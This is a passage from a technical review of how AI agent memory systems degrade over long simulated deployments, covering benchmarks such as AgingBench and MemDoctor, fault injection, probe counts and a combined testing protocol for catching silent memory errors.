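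U-Fuzz looks for distinct failures and returns to promising areas, so these counts are not failure rates. They also include some problems a user might never notice. For instance, U-Fuzz records a failure if an old fact ranks above its update, even if the agent then gives the right answer.

### Memory or reasoning?

Whether these are failures of memory or of reasoning depends partly on the test. In *Keep It InMind*, the memory system was usually at fault because the fact never reached the model. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memories mislead agents, found that 61–62% of errors with Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem occurred after the system had retrieved the right memory. Those errors look more like poor reasoning. But the refund tasks show that the two kinds of failure overlap, since the same model succeeded much more often when its memory system no longer supplied an outdated amount.

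The distinction determines what a memory vendor can fix and fairly promise. If the right fact never reaches the model, the vendor needs better retrieval or a permanent profile. If the model receives conflicting facts, the vendor can add dates or remove the old versions. If the model has one clear, relevant fact and still ignores it, improving the store will do little, and the customer may need a different model. A vendor that reports only retrieval scores leaves out this last group of errors, which its customers still experience.

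The distinction makes little difference to users because they usually can't replace the memory system or the model separately. They can avoid the need for retrieval by repeating the allergy in the request, but then they are doing what the memory was supposed to do.

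## How memory accuracy changes over a long simulated deployment

Most memory tests check an agent's memory once, at the end of a history. To find out whether that memory gets worse with use, researchers have to ask about the same facts repeatedly as the history grows.

Cheng, Ru and colleagues (2026), in *AMemGym*, tested memory accuracy over time with 20 simulated users whose circumstances changed over ten periods. After every period, they asked the same ten questions about each user. When they supplied the user's current circumstances, every model scored above 80%. When the models had to rely on the conversations, most of them eventually fell to less than half of that. In tests of memory systems, failures to store and to retrieve facts both became more common as the conversations continued.

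*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) describes AgingBench, a more detailed experiment from the University of Texas at Austin. The current version covers six scenarios, ten memory systems and six models, with histories of 50 to 200 sessions. The project's website has displayed figures from the first version, such as an 85% drop in recall over ten sessions. Those figures do not apply to the current version because the first used different scenarios and measures.

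### Four ways for memory to get worse

Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms and measure a loss for each, with zero meaning no loss.

A system loses details to compression when it shortens what it stores, for example by replacing the dose of a medicine with "a daily medication". The loss is the share of early facts whose values are missing from the store by the end of the deployment.

Interference occurs when similar records keep an agent from recalling a fact that is still in the store. In an illustration on the project's website, a software team sets a target of 85% for test coverage and later reports reaching 87%. An agent asked for the target answers 87%, although both records are intact and the target never changed. The loss from interference is the fall in accuracy between the first and last rounds of questions, counting only facts that are still in the store.

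Revision errors occur when a fact changes and the agent uses the wrong version. For example, a user with a shellfish allergy learns that they also react to squid and octopus. The agent still remembers only "shellfish", so it sounds well informed when it approves an order of calamari, which is squid. The loss is the share of changed facts for which the final answer gives an earlier version.

Maintenance covers harm from what the operator does to the memory, such as clearing old conversations or replacing the model that writes the records. The current version tests only model replacement. It runs the same history with and without the replacement, and the loss is the additional share of facts that go missing when the model changes.

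### How the simulation runs

A program generates each history, which Zhu and colleagues call a timeline. It starts with everyday conversations adapted from LongMemEval-S and inserts short exchanges that contain the facts to remember. In one timeline, a user asks for help booking a library study room and mentions that their membership number is 46912. Later sessions contain the library numbers of 12 other people, such as the user's uncle and cousin, and six remarks that mention the library but give no number.

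The memory system receives the sessions one at a time. After each session t, it updates its memory:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t)

M_t is the memory before the session, H_t is the session's conversation, and U is the system's method of updating.

In the main experiment, each history has 50 sessions, and the program runs its probes at ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50. All the lasting facts arrive in the first eight sessions, so a later fall in accuracy on those facts comes from what happened to them afterwards. Other probes cover facts that keep changing, chains of linked facts, and counts, such as how many vendors took part in a festival.

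Every answer must be a name or a number, so simple rules can mark it without an LLM judge. The program planted the facts, so it can also check whether a wrong answer belongs to someone else or to an earlier date. GPT-6 Sol answered 99.0% of the probes correctly when it could read the full history, so the questions are answerable. The same model flagged 3.7% of the audited probes as ambiguous or otherwise faulty, and a check of the marking found that about 0.3% of answers had been marked incorrectly. Both rates are lower than the error rate of LoCoMo's answer key alone, which is wrong for 6.4% of the usual questions.

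### No system did best on all four

The table shows the losses for seven of the ten memory systems after 50 sessions. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-6 family, maintained each memory and answered the questions.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search over the original text | 0% | 37% | 54% | not applicable |
| MemoryOS | 0% | 22% | 85% | 0% |
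| Mem0 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 1% |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11% | 9% | 0% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9% | 3% | 6% | 18% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 56% | 21% | 13% | 24% |
| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 97% | 17% | 4% | −1% |

Similarity search kept every message word for word, but its accuracy on the lasting facts fell from about 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50. The facts stayed the same between those sessions, and the only change was that the user had talked about similar things. If a task needed ten such facts and errors were independent, the chance of getting all of them right would fall from about 90% to less than 1%.

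The system in the last row has the lowest revision loss, but that is no reason to choose it, because it had lost nearly all the lasting facts. A changed fact that is no longer in the store counts as a revision error only if the agent still gives an old version. The system's interference loss is also hard to interpret, because so few facts were left to measure.

SimpleMem came close to the best result in every column. But with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-6 Luna, its interference loss was 29% and its revision loss was 43%. Each figure is an average over 18 timelines that often differed widely, so small gaps in the table, such as the one between SimpleMem and the notebook on revision, could be due to chance. The gap between MemoryOS and similarity search on revision is probably too large to be due to chance.

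### Finding the stage that needs repair

MemFail located errors by having a judge inspect the store, and Cheng and colleagues did it by asking the assistant about each underlying fact. AgingBench replaces parts of the memory system with perfect versions and measures how much the accuracy improves. The same probe runs under three conditions:

- **P1:** the system runs as usual.
- **P2:** the system keeps its own store, but the test software fetches every relevant record for the answering model.
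- **P3:** the software supplies the relevant messages from the original conversations.

Under P2 and P3 the answering model also receives the competing information, such as the uncle's library number, and nothing marks which is which. The errors at each stage are then

read error = P2 − P1

write error = P3 − P2

use error = 1 − P3

Suppose a system answers 55% of the probes correctly as it normally runs, 70% with perfect retrieval and 95% with the original messages. Its read error is 15 percentage points (70 − 55), its write error is 25 points (95 − 70) and its use error is 5 points (100 − 95), which add up to its total error rate of 45%. The developer should look first at how the system writes its records, since a better search could recover at most 15 points.

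An error rate alone would not be enough, as one probe shows. The user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while CoinWatch, a finance tracker belonging to someone called Alex, works with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven systems wrongly named StarlingBank as the bank for the user's app. Three of those six, including similarity search, answered correctly under P2, so their stores were good enough. Similarity search had found both banks but missed the messages identifying CoinWatch as Alex's.

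The other three systems recovered only under P3. Mem0 had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" referred to. No record linked PennyTrack to ZephyrBank, so a better search would not have helped.

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, used a similar method on 48 synthetic histories with two small open models. They attributed 80% of the lost accuracy to the write stage when a model kept notes, and 81% to retrieval when the system searched the original text. This agrees with the AgingBench cases and is expected from the designs, since taking notes discards text and searching the original does not.

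### Why this is a diagnosis and not a full causal account

The results depend on the order in which the software replaces the parts. In the example with 55%, 70% and 95%, the write error of 0.25 is the gain from better records when retrieval is perfect. If the developer improved only the records, the system's own search might still miss many of them, and the gain could be much smaller. The two improvements could also reinforce each other, because clearer records are easier to find.

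P3 also gives the model cleaner material than it would ever have in use. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran another condition that mixed the original messages with the material the model received under P1. For Mem0 at session 50, the use error rose from 2% to 20%, while for similarity search it stayed at 2%. The standard calculation can therefore underestimate how often a model fails to use evidence that is mixed with rewritten records.

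Some systems put the whole memory into the context window, so they have no search step to replace. For these, Zhu and colleagues skip P2 and check whether the right value appears in the memory text. They count a read error if the value is there but the answer is wrong, and a write error if the value is missing. The calculation also assumes that accuracy never falls from one condition to the next, and they report cases that clearly break this assumption as anomalies. They say the method points to a candidate for repair, which seems the right amount to claim.

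### Wrong answers in place of refusals

As a history grows, wrong but well-formed answers tend to replace refusals. In an AgingBench example of how this can happen, a user says in session 4 that they are loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence and never mentions it again. Later sessions include remarks about the favourite brands of a neighbour, a former roommate and a colleague.

GPT-4o-mini kept a notebook for this user and recorded VelvetEssence as a preferred store. At session 12, the agent answered a question about the user's favourite cosmetics brand with the neighbour's brand, MoonAura, although the note about VelvetEssence was still in the notebook. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in a single update and kept five. At the next two checkpoints, the agent answered that it didn't have the information, so a user would have known that something was wrong. By session 35, the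 notebook had filled up again with notes from later sessions, and the agent answered first with the colleague's brand and then with the roommate's.

The loss was therefore easiest to notice just after it happened. New records did not restore the missing fact, but the agent could use them to produce a plausible answer.

This does not always happen. GPT-6 Luna lost the same fact from a summary that it rewrote after every session. The line about VelvetEssence moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%, and the software cut off the end whenever the summary exceeded its length limit. At the four checkpoints after the brand disappeared from the summary, the agent declined to answer three times and named a wrong brand once.

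Revision errors give a broader measure, because each one is by definition an answer that was once correct. With MemoryOS, the agent made this error on 85% of the changed facts. A user who had forgotten exactly when a fact changed could easily accept such an answer.

The test itself encourages wrong answers, though. Its instructions require the final answer to be only the requested name or number, and they don't mention that the agent can say it doesn't know. The agents sometimes declined to answer anyway, but an agent told to admit gaps would probably decline more often and make fewer errors. The test is therefore better evidence that information is lost or confused than of how often a deployed agent would guess instead of admitting it doesn't know.

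Zhu and colleagues also gave the agents tasks that needed the same facts, such as drafting an email to the user's current nutritionist. A draft that leaves the name blank counts as a failure, but the user would see the blank and fill it in, whereas a draft addressed to the wrong nutritionist is easier to send by mistake.

### Counts and histories of change

Some questions need every version of a fact. In one timeline, a user keeps moving to new coworking spaces. Zhu and colleagues asked for the current one, the one before it and the number so far. They did this with 200-session histories in which each such fact had between 6 and 30 versions, and GPT-6 Luna gave the answers:

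| Versions | Search: current | Search: previous | Search: number | Full record: current | Full record: previous | Full record: number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97% | 93% | 69% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 82% | 46% | 97% | 89% | 61% |
| 20 | 53% | 21% | 0% | 94% | 78% | 17% |
| 30 | 32% | 8% | 0% | 83% | 64% | 6% |

Similarity search becomes much less accurate once a fact has more versions than one search returns. More surprisingly, the model failed to count the changes even when it was given the full record of messages. Accuracy on facts that never changed stayed at 96% or higher throughout, so the length of the history alone does not explain the decline.

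The errors with the full record may be less fundamental than they look. The test covered only 12 timelines, and the model ran at low reasoning effort and had to reply with just a number. A stronger model that listed the versions before counting them would probably do better. A memory system could also avoid the problem by storing each change as a row in a table, since ordinary software can count rows without error.

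*Unable to Forget* (2025) found a similar confusion when values were updated repeatedly within a single context window. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest update. With more updates, the models also returned much older values.

*MemDerive* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) tested facts that no message states and the agent has to work out from several other facts. One question is how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country. The answer depends on where she is based, where each hotel is and which country each city belongs to. When Vera cancels a foreign hotel and books one in her home country for the same trip, the answer changes even though the message doesn't mention the number of foreign trips.

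Four memory systems answered between 30% and 48% of these questions correctly, while a simple keyword search got 58%. The same answering model got 80% when given the whole history and 96% when given only the messages it needed. So the model could nearly always do the reasoning, but the memory systems rarely gave it everything it needed. Most often, when an intermediate fact was missing, the system could supply it in answer to a direct question but had not retrieved it for the larger one.

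Gao and colleagues also repeated questions as new messages arrived. The memory systems updated 82% of the answers when a message stated the change, but only 41% when the change had to be inferred. They answered correctly more than 90% of the time when nothing had changed, so a test made up mostly of stable facts would have missed the problem.

### Replacing the model behind the memory

Developers regularly replace their models, and users may not know when this happens. In AgingBench's maintenance test, one model writes the memory up to session 30, and then another takes over. The first model still answers the questions, so any additional loss of accuracy comes from how the new model handles the stored memory.

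When GPT-4o-mini replaced the more capable GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost 18% more of the stored facts and the rewritten summary lost 24% more than in runs without a model change. With 18 timelines, the first figure is about three standard errors from zero and the second only about two, so the evidence for the summary is weaker. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-6 Luna saved about 21% of the notebook's facts. Memory systems such as MemoryOS and SimpleMem lost nothing in either direction, probably because a new model rarely had to rewrite their old records.

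Moving the background rewriting to a cheaper model would be the riskier of these two changes. The agent that talks to the user would stay the same, but facts would gradually go missing over the following sessions.

Goyal and Ray tested the reverse arrangement, in which a new model reads notes that another model wrote. Llama 3.1 was 9.9 percentage points more accurate when it read Qwen 2.5's notes than when it read its own, while Qwen was 13.3 points less accurate with Llama's notes. This is probably because Qwen wrote fuller notes. In an early check, its notes contained 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 65% for Llama's. When the models instead filled in a fixed set of fields, such as a project's deadline, it made almost no difference which model had filled them in.

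An incomplete upgrade can also limit search accuracy. When Goyal and Ray moved to the next version of an embedding model, accuracy rose by 11.9 points after they reconverted every passage, but by only 5.0 points when they had reconverted half. The database accepted the mixture without an error because vectors from the two versions have the same length, even though they are not comparable.

Attempts to repair the notes succeeded only when they used the original conversations. The aim was to bring a new model back to at least 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. Rewriting the inherited notes achieved this for none of the 48 histories, while rebuilding them from the original conversations achieved it for 34 of 48 in one direction.

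### What a stronger model repairs

Zhu and colleagues also compared models on the same lasting facts. The table gives approximate accuracy at session 8 and session 50:

| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Similarity search | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
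| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

A stronger language model helps with the stages it performs. It is better at reading the full history and at writing, editing and reading a notebook. In similarity search, the language model chooses the search terms and reads the results, but an embedding model decides which passages come back. With this method, most of the decline in accuracy remained after a change of language model.

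The bottom row is an exception because there the language model writes the summary. Claude Haiku 5.5 had nearly all the facts at session 8 and almost none at session 50. If accuracy is a fair guide to how many facts were left, about 94% of them survived each session, which compounds to a loss of more than 90% over 42 sessions. The software limited each summary to about 2% of the length of the history it replaced. A better model can choose what to keep within that limit, but it can't predict that a later question will be about a skincare brand from session 4.

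With GPT-6 Luna, similarity search did better than the notebook at session 8 but worse at session 50, so a comparison at one length may not hold at another. At session 50, none of the three designs with a memory did better than the full history for either of the two newer models.

### How far the simulation resembles real use

The histories are artificially dense. In the 50-session version, each changing fact has 24 versions, so the user finds a new coworking space about every two sessions. Each lasting fact has 12 rivals, which is plausible for the allergies of friends and relatives but unlikely for library numbers. Zhu and colleagues chose this density to make failures measurable and do not claim that it reflects a typical user's life. The rate of decline is therefore not a forecast of what a customer would see after 50 sessions.

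None of the six models was a leading one at the end of 2026. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.0% with the full history, which suggests that larger models would read long records better. It is less clear whether they would improve memory systems that rely on search or very short summaries.

The agents also took no part in the conversations, which were the same for every system. A deployed agent affects its own history by asking questions, making suggestions and sometimes repeating its mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared fixed conversations with ones the agent took part in and found that some memory designs moved by up to three places in a ranking of ten, although the scores changed by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. AgingBench also can't show whether a user would correct a wrong answer at session 12 and so prevent later ones.

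There are no field data, and Zhu and colleagues name a comparison with records from deployed agents as the next step. In the meantime, a larger simulation would be cheap, since testing one memory system with GPT-6 Luna on 18 timelines cost between about $1 and $18 in recorded model charges.

### Whether "ageing" is a fair name

The word "aging" fits interference best, because a stored fact becomes harder to find as similar records accumulate, even if the user's life stays the same and nobody changes the software. It also fits compression loss from repeated rewriting. But some of the compression loss occurs when the system first writes a fact, as with GPT-6 Luna's summaries, which supported only about half of the right answers at session 8. "Aging" doesn't describe this kind of loss, such as when an agent never records an allergy.

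The decline also depends on the amount of competing material in the history rather than on elapsed time. Zhu and colleagues put as much competing material into the 50-session histories as they would otherwise spread over 200 sessions. An agent could therefore decline in weeks with a talkative user but might take years with a quiet one.

Revision fits the pattern of gradual accumulation less well, because an agent can give an old address the day after the user moves. In StaleBench, a search often returned the wrong version of a fact even when there were only two, though the problem grows as versions accumulate. Maintenance happens at a particular moment. Zhu and colleagues separate mechanisms driven by accumulation from those driven by events.

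The biological comparison also wrongly implies that decline is inevitable and permanent. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no decline over 50 sessions when it could read the full record, and Goyal and Ray restored many damaged notes from the original conversations. Software engineers have a more exact word for decline caused by maintenance, "regression", and an established way to deal with it, which is to run the same tests before and after every change.

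## Test designs that expose silent corruption

Running the same tests before and after a change reveals a silent error only if the tester gets the right answers from a source other than the memory being tested.

### A record of the truth outside the memory

Suppose an agent has stored "User is allergic to shellfish" for a user who said peanuts. Asking the agent again would not reveal the error, nor would reading the entry on a settings page or checking that a record supports the agent's answer. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) planted 133 plausible wrong values in the memory of an assistant that handles text and images. When a planted value led to a wrong answer, the assistant cited the false record as evidence 97% of the time. The model that had built the memory then checked the answers against the store, including earlier versions of each record, and found nothing wrong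 in two-thirds of these cases.

The original conversation is a better reference, but someone has to turn it into an answer key. If a language model does this, it can misread a sentence in the same way as the memory system, and the test will then count the wrong answer as correct. LoCoMo's key, which is wrong for 6.4% of the usual questions, shows how many errors this step can introduce. It is safer to decide the facts first and write the conversations from them.

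### From script to questions

Spencer uses this order in *Ground Truth First*. The test takes five steps to build:

1. A program draws up a timeline of facts about an invented user. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a class for how quickly it is likely to change, and a channel, which can be a chat, an email the user sent or an email the user received.
2. A language model, Amazon's Nova Pro, turns each event on the timeline into a chat or an email, working from a list of facts to include.
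3. A checker looks for each listed fact in the text. If one is missing, the model writes the text again. After several failures, the text goes into the test with a warning.
4. The program fills in question templates from the timeline. It never reads the conversations, so a misreading cannot get into the answer key.
5. Another model reads all the chats and emails and tries to answer every question. Spencer removes the questions it gets wrong.

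The program can use the dates to test the agent with the same question at different times. If a user lives in Leeds until May and then in York, the right answer to "Where does the user live?" depends on when the agent has to answer. Spencer calls these as-of-date questions.

In the last step, 215 of 220 generated questions passed. The other five depended on facts that appeared only in emails from other people, such as a relative, and the model declined to treat those facts as established. The same caution protects an agent from malicious emails, but it can also make the agent reject true facts, and removing these questions leaves that failure out of the test.

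The checker looks for missing facts but not for additions. If Nova Pro adds a sister to the user's family who isn't in the script, a memory system that correctly records her will seem to have invented her. The last step exposed one case of invented content, but it was not designed to find every such case.

### Results over nine weeks

Spencer compared four memory designs over nine simulated weeks. The first is a curated summary, a set of notes with a length limit that loses entries when space runs short. The second runs similarity search over stored records, with no length limit. The third is a graph that also keeps everything and labels other people's claims with the name of the person who made them. The fourth is a layered design that combines the graph with a summary written from it and a separate search for each question.

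Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 marked them. Six invented users had 18 questions each at weeks 3, 6 and 9, and Spencer ran everything three times, so each figure in the table is based on 324 answers:

| System | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated summary | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
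| Layered design | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Full history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |
| No memory | 16.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |

The curated summary scored 5 points higher than the graph at week 3 but 12 points lower at week 9. A developer who stopped testing at week 3 would have chosen the summary, which was the worse option for a user who stayed longer.

Spencer attributes the reversal to the summary's length limit. On questions about the earliest material, the summary's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose from 94.4% to 100%. But these are only a sixth of the questions, so they account for about 5 of the 17 points by which the gap between the summary and the graph moved. The full-history baseline also rose by 6.5 points, perhaps because the later questions were easier. Relative to that baseline, the summary lost about 9 points, which the length limit could explain, and the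 graph gained about 8, which the limit could not explain.

With only six users, the statistical evidence can't be very strong. The graph's lead over the summary grew for five of them and stayed the same for the sixth. Even if all six had changed in the same direction, random changes would produce that result with probability 2/2⁶, or about 3%. Four of the six users also came from the same type of script and shared an outline of events at work.

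Spencer had a second judge, DeepSeek V3.2, re-mark all 8,985 answers from the four designs and the full-history baseline, including those from a shorter test with 14 users. DeepSeek agreed with Sonnet on 88% of the answers but was much stricter, rejecting 1,029 that Sonnet had accepted and accepting only 54 that Sonnet had rejected. The reversal held under DeepSeek's marking, and the graph's lead grew for all six users. But the judges disagreed on whether the layered design was more accurate than reading the full history. At week 9, the layered design scored 93.2% and the full history 88.9% under Sonnet, compared with 80.2% and 84.0% under DeepSeek. The layered design's clearer advantage is that it read about half as many tokens per question.

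Even the nine-week histories are short, at roughly 5,200 tokens each, less than a third of an average LoCoMo conversation. The curated summary used about 1,200 tokens. The test therefore shows what happens when a history outgrows a small store, but not after months of heavy use.

Spencer's own open-source library, Veracium, uses the layered design. Spencer changed the design in response to results from the shorter test, but finalized it before generating the six nine-week users. When the paper appeared, the library was public but the test generator, histories and logs were not, so outsiders could not yet repeat the comparison.

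### Weak records and confident errors

The script also lets testers check the stored memories without questioning the agent. For 11 users from the shorter test, Sonnet compared the memories with the scripted facts and marked each fact as correct, distorted or absent. When a fact was distorted or absent, the agent got the question about it wrong 24.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% when the record was correct. Of all the wrong answers, 79% concerned facts that were distorted or absent in the store.

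This link doesn't prove that weak records caused the errors, because some facts may be hard both to record and to use. Sonnet also graded both the stores and the answers, so a quirk in its grading could make the link look stronger than it is.

The same figures show that a question-and-answer test can miss much of the damage to a memory store. The agent answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly even though the underlying fact was distorted in the store or absent from it. The damaged detail may not have mattered for that question, or the agent may have found the answer in another record. A later task might still need that detail.

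In the nine-week test, the layered design gave 132 wrong answers out of 972. Of these, 124 (93.9%) were confident wrong specifics, meaning definite but false answers. In the other eight, the agent said that it didn't know. Similarity search made 263 errors, of which 165 (62.7%) were confident. The layered design gave fewer confident wrong answers, but a user was less likely to notice any given error.

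Answers counted as abstentions if they matched a short list of phrases, such as "don't know" and "no record", and nobody has checked this rule against human judgement. Under DeepSeek's stricter marking, 85.4% of the layered design's errors were confident, still the highest share of the four designs, but the layered design no longer gave clearly fewer confident wrong answers than the others.

### Injecting faults

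Scripted facts reveal the errors that a system makes by itself. In fault injection, the tester instead introduces an error by changing one known thing and holding the rest fixed, then checks whether the answer changes and whether anyone notices. The experiment in which researchers altered a web agent's notes was a small example. Meng and colleagues automate the method with U-Fuzz, which also makes unrelated changes as a control.

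*MemDoctor* shows why such controls matter. For each planted error, Jiang and colleagues also ran a control that only reordered the sentences of the same record. Wrong values led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% for the controls, and missing facts did so in 28%, compared with 3%. When the researchers restored the right fact, 209 of the 267 wrong answers across all types of error became correct. Another 55, about a fifth, were due to chance or also occurred in the control, so without these checks the researchers would have blamed them on the planted errors.

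In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a wrong value raised the error rate by 68 percentage points when no other record or image held the right answer, and by 10 points when one did. A wrong entry about a peanut allergy that the user mentioned only once is an example of the more harmful case. Jiang and colleagues planted only one error at a time, so they did not test what happens when several records contain the same false value.

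In October 2026, Liu and colleagues used the method on control information, such as the marks that show whether a record is current or deleted. They took 731 tasks from LongMemEval, Memora and OAKS, a benchmark based on novels, and applied two or three faults to each, which gave 2,080 matched pairs. A fault could remove a mark, label an outdated record as current, reverse a record's status or leave two conflicting records active. They ran each task with the correct marks, with the fault and with the marks restored, and kept the stored text, question and model the same.

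In one case, a user asks for this week's to-do list, and the store contains two items. When the researchers removed the control information for one item, the model received only the other. All six models in the study answered correctly before the fault, incorrectly with it, and correctly again after the repair. A user who had forgotten the missing item would see nothing wrong with the list.

For a closer evaluation, the researchers selected 300 sets of three answers and could mark 298 of them:

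| Benchmark | Right marks | With the fault | Marks restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval, correct answers | 70.9% | 30.4% | 69.6% |
| Memora, FAMA score out of 100 | 67.1 | 36.5 | 62.7 |

Some fall was inevitable, since a model cannot use a record it never receives. Restoring the marks recovered most of the loss, which is good evidence that the marks caused it. The results don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they don't show how many of the failures were silent.

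Liu and colleagues report other limits. The 300 sets were not a random sample, and some used the same task. They scored all 2,080 pairs with a simple marking program that agreed with a more careful evaluation on only 60 of 96 LongMemEval answers, so they treat its result, an average fall of 27.6 points, as a rough proxy. Deletions occur only in the Memora tasks, so the study can't show whether they are more or less harmful than other changes. The repair used the benchmark's record of which memories were valid, and a deployed agent has no such record. The study also doesn't measure whether such faults harm users.

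The researchers also ran 30 LongMemEval tasks twice without any fault. The average score differed by only 3.3 points between the runs, but nine of the 30 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. A single changed answer after an injected fault is therefore weak evidence that the fault caused the change.

### How many probes are enough

If a fraction p of records is corrupt and a tester checks n records at random, the chance of meeting at least one corrupt record is

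P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that 300 random probes find at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 100 probes, the chance is only 63%. If 300 random probes find no errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

Small tests leave much more room for doubt. Spencer included 14 probes with false or suspicious claims from emails, one per user in the shorter test. The graph never presented such a claim as fact, but if the probes are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%. Running each probe three times did not help much, because there were still only 14 different probes.

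The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every corrupt record. In the LoCoMo audit, the judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers. If a judge missed the same share of corrupt records, it would catch only 37% of them, and the tester would need about 810 probes instead of 300. Even with perfect marking, a tester needs about 1,500 independent probes to measure an error rate of 1% to within half a percentage point.

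Probes from the same user are often not independent. Suppose one user in 100 has a badly damaged store and the rest have perfect ones. A tester who spreads 300 probes over ten users has less than a 10% chance of including a damaged store. With one probe for each of 300 users, the chance is 95%, though a single probe might still miss the damage. To show whether errors are concentrated among a few users, a test needs many users with several probes each.

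### Why costly facts need their own probes

Random probes mostly test ordinary facts. Suppose each user has 1,000 records, one of which lists an allergy, and that record is wrong for one user in 100. Only one record in 100,000 is then a wrong allergy record, so a tester would need about 300,000 random probes for a 95% chance of finding one. A tester who checked only allergy records would need about 300 probes for the same chance.

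In one of Spencer's examples, the system stored a permanent allergy as the user's current state of health, then replaced it with a passing cold. The replacement rule worked as intended, but the system had put the allergy in the wrong category. Random questions about films and holidays would be unlikely to reveal this error.

Before running the test, the tester should list the facts that could cause serious harm if the agent got them wrong. For a personal agent, these might include allergies, medicines, spending limits, delivery addresses, standing instructions and who may see which information. The tester should inspect the stored record of each fact, ask the agent about it directly, and set a task that depends on it without mentioning it, such as ordering Thai food for a user with a food allergy. These results should be kept separate from those of the random probes, because the extra questions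 about high-risk facts would distort the average.

### A combined protocol

No single test covers all these errors, but eight parts can share one set of simulated users:

| Part | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts | Lost, distorted and wrongly attributed facts | Errors that arise only in real conversations | Writing and checking the histories |
| Direct inspection of the store | Damage that has not yet affected an answer | Failures to retrieve or use a record | Access to the store and marking of its records |
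| As-of-date questions | Outdated facts and the loss of early ones | Facts that no question covers | Repeating the questions at each date |
| No-memory and full-history controls | Questions a model can guess, and errors that are not due to memory | The stage at which memory failed | Reading the full history for every question |
| Model and version changes | Losses after an upgrade, and results that hold for only one model | Changes the tester doesn't know about | Building the stores again |
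| Injected faults | Errors that the agent and its monitoring fail to notice | How often such faults occur naturally | Copies of each store and control edits |
| Repeated runs | Answers that vary by chance | Errors that occur every time | Another full set of answers for each run |
| Separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions | Confident errors hidden by an average | Whether a user would notice a wrong answer | A clear marking rule and a human check |

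Before the main run, the tester should make sure the test can detect a fault. Goyal and Ray checked that scores fell when they removed the memory, recovered when they supplied the right evidence and declined as they corrupted more of the store. These checks exposed four bugs in their software. They also used random codes as answers, which no model could know from training. They fixed their main hypotheses in a signed file before collecting the results.

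The planted facts should include important facts that the user mentions only once, facts that change, similar facts about other people, and claims that appear only in received emails. At each test date, the tester asks the agent the questions using a copy of its memory store, because the agent may otherwise save its answers and change what the next test measures.

Testers can inspect stored records only if the product exposes them. Chen and colleagues needed to list the records that each session had produced. Zep offered no way to do this, so they left it out of their results for storing facts. A system that stores facts almost perfectly can still answer questions wrongly. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) traced a sample of facts into several stores and found that MemoryOS had kept 98.4% of them without any loss. But with GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryOS answered only 80% of LongMemEval-S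 questions correctly, compared with 90% for a two-round search of the original text.

When the store and the answer disagree, a log of memory operations can show where the error began. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) turns these operations into a graph that a tester can follow from a wrong answer back to the step that caused it. If there is no such log, a tester can use the P1 to P3 comparison in AgingBench instead.

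Controls provide reference points for judging a memory system's score. In *Memory Tax*, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 17.6% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly with no history, 84.0% with the full history and 92.8% with only the relevant evidence. The memory systems A-Mem and SimpleMem both scored 84.0%, the same as the full history. Two smaller models scored about half as much as Luna with no history, so a tester can't use one model's no-history score as the baseline for another. Wang also recommends a control with random passages.

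To test the effect of a model change, the tester should replace one component at a time. In one study, He and colleagues built memory stores with three models and read each store with different models. Changing the reading model shifted the score more for many memory systems than for a plain search of the original text.

Injected faults should include wrong values, missing facts and incorrect control marks, each paired with a harmless edit for comparison. The tester records whether the agent gives a wrong answer, expresses doubt or corrects the error from other evidence, and whether the operator's logs show any sign of the fault. A fault counts as a silent error if it changes the answer and neither the agent's response nor the logs show that anything is wrong. Some copies of the memory should contain the same false value in several records, a case Jiang and colleagues left out.

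*MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of the same system on LoCoMo, with settings meant to make the model's output as consistent as possible, and the total scores differed by at most 0.84 percentage points. Individual answers can still change between runs when the total is stable, as nine of 30 did for Liu and colleagues. The tester should therefore record how often each probe fails, and also build some stores from scratch more than once, because repeating the questions on one store only tests the same records.

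Counting wrong answers separately from unanswered questions can change how a result looks. Mem0's accuracy nearly halved when Chen and colleagues lengthened the histories. Its wrong answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%, while the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 28% to 55%. Memory became much less useful, but the additional failures were ones a user could see. The accuracy score would have been the same if every lost answer had become a confident mistake.

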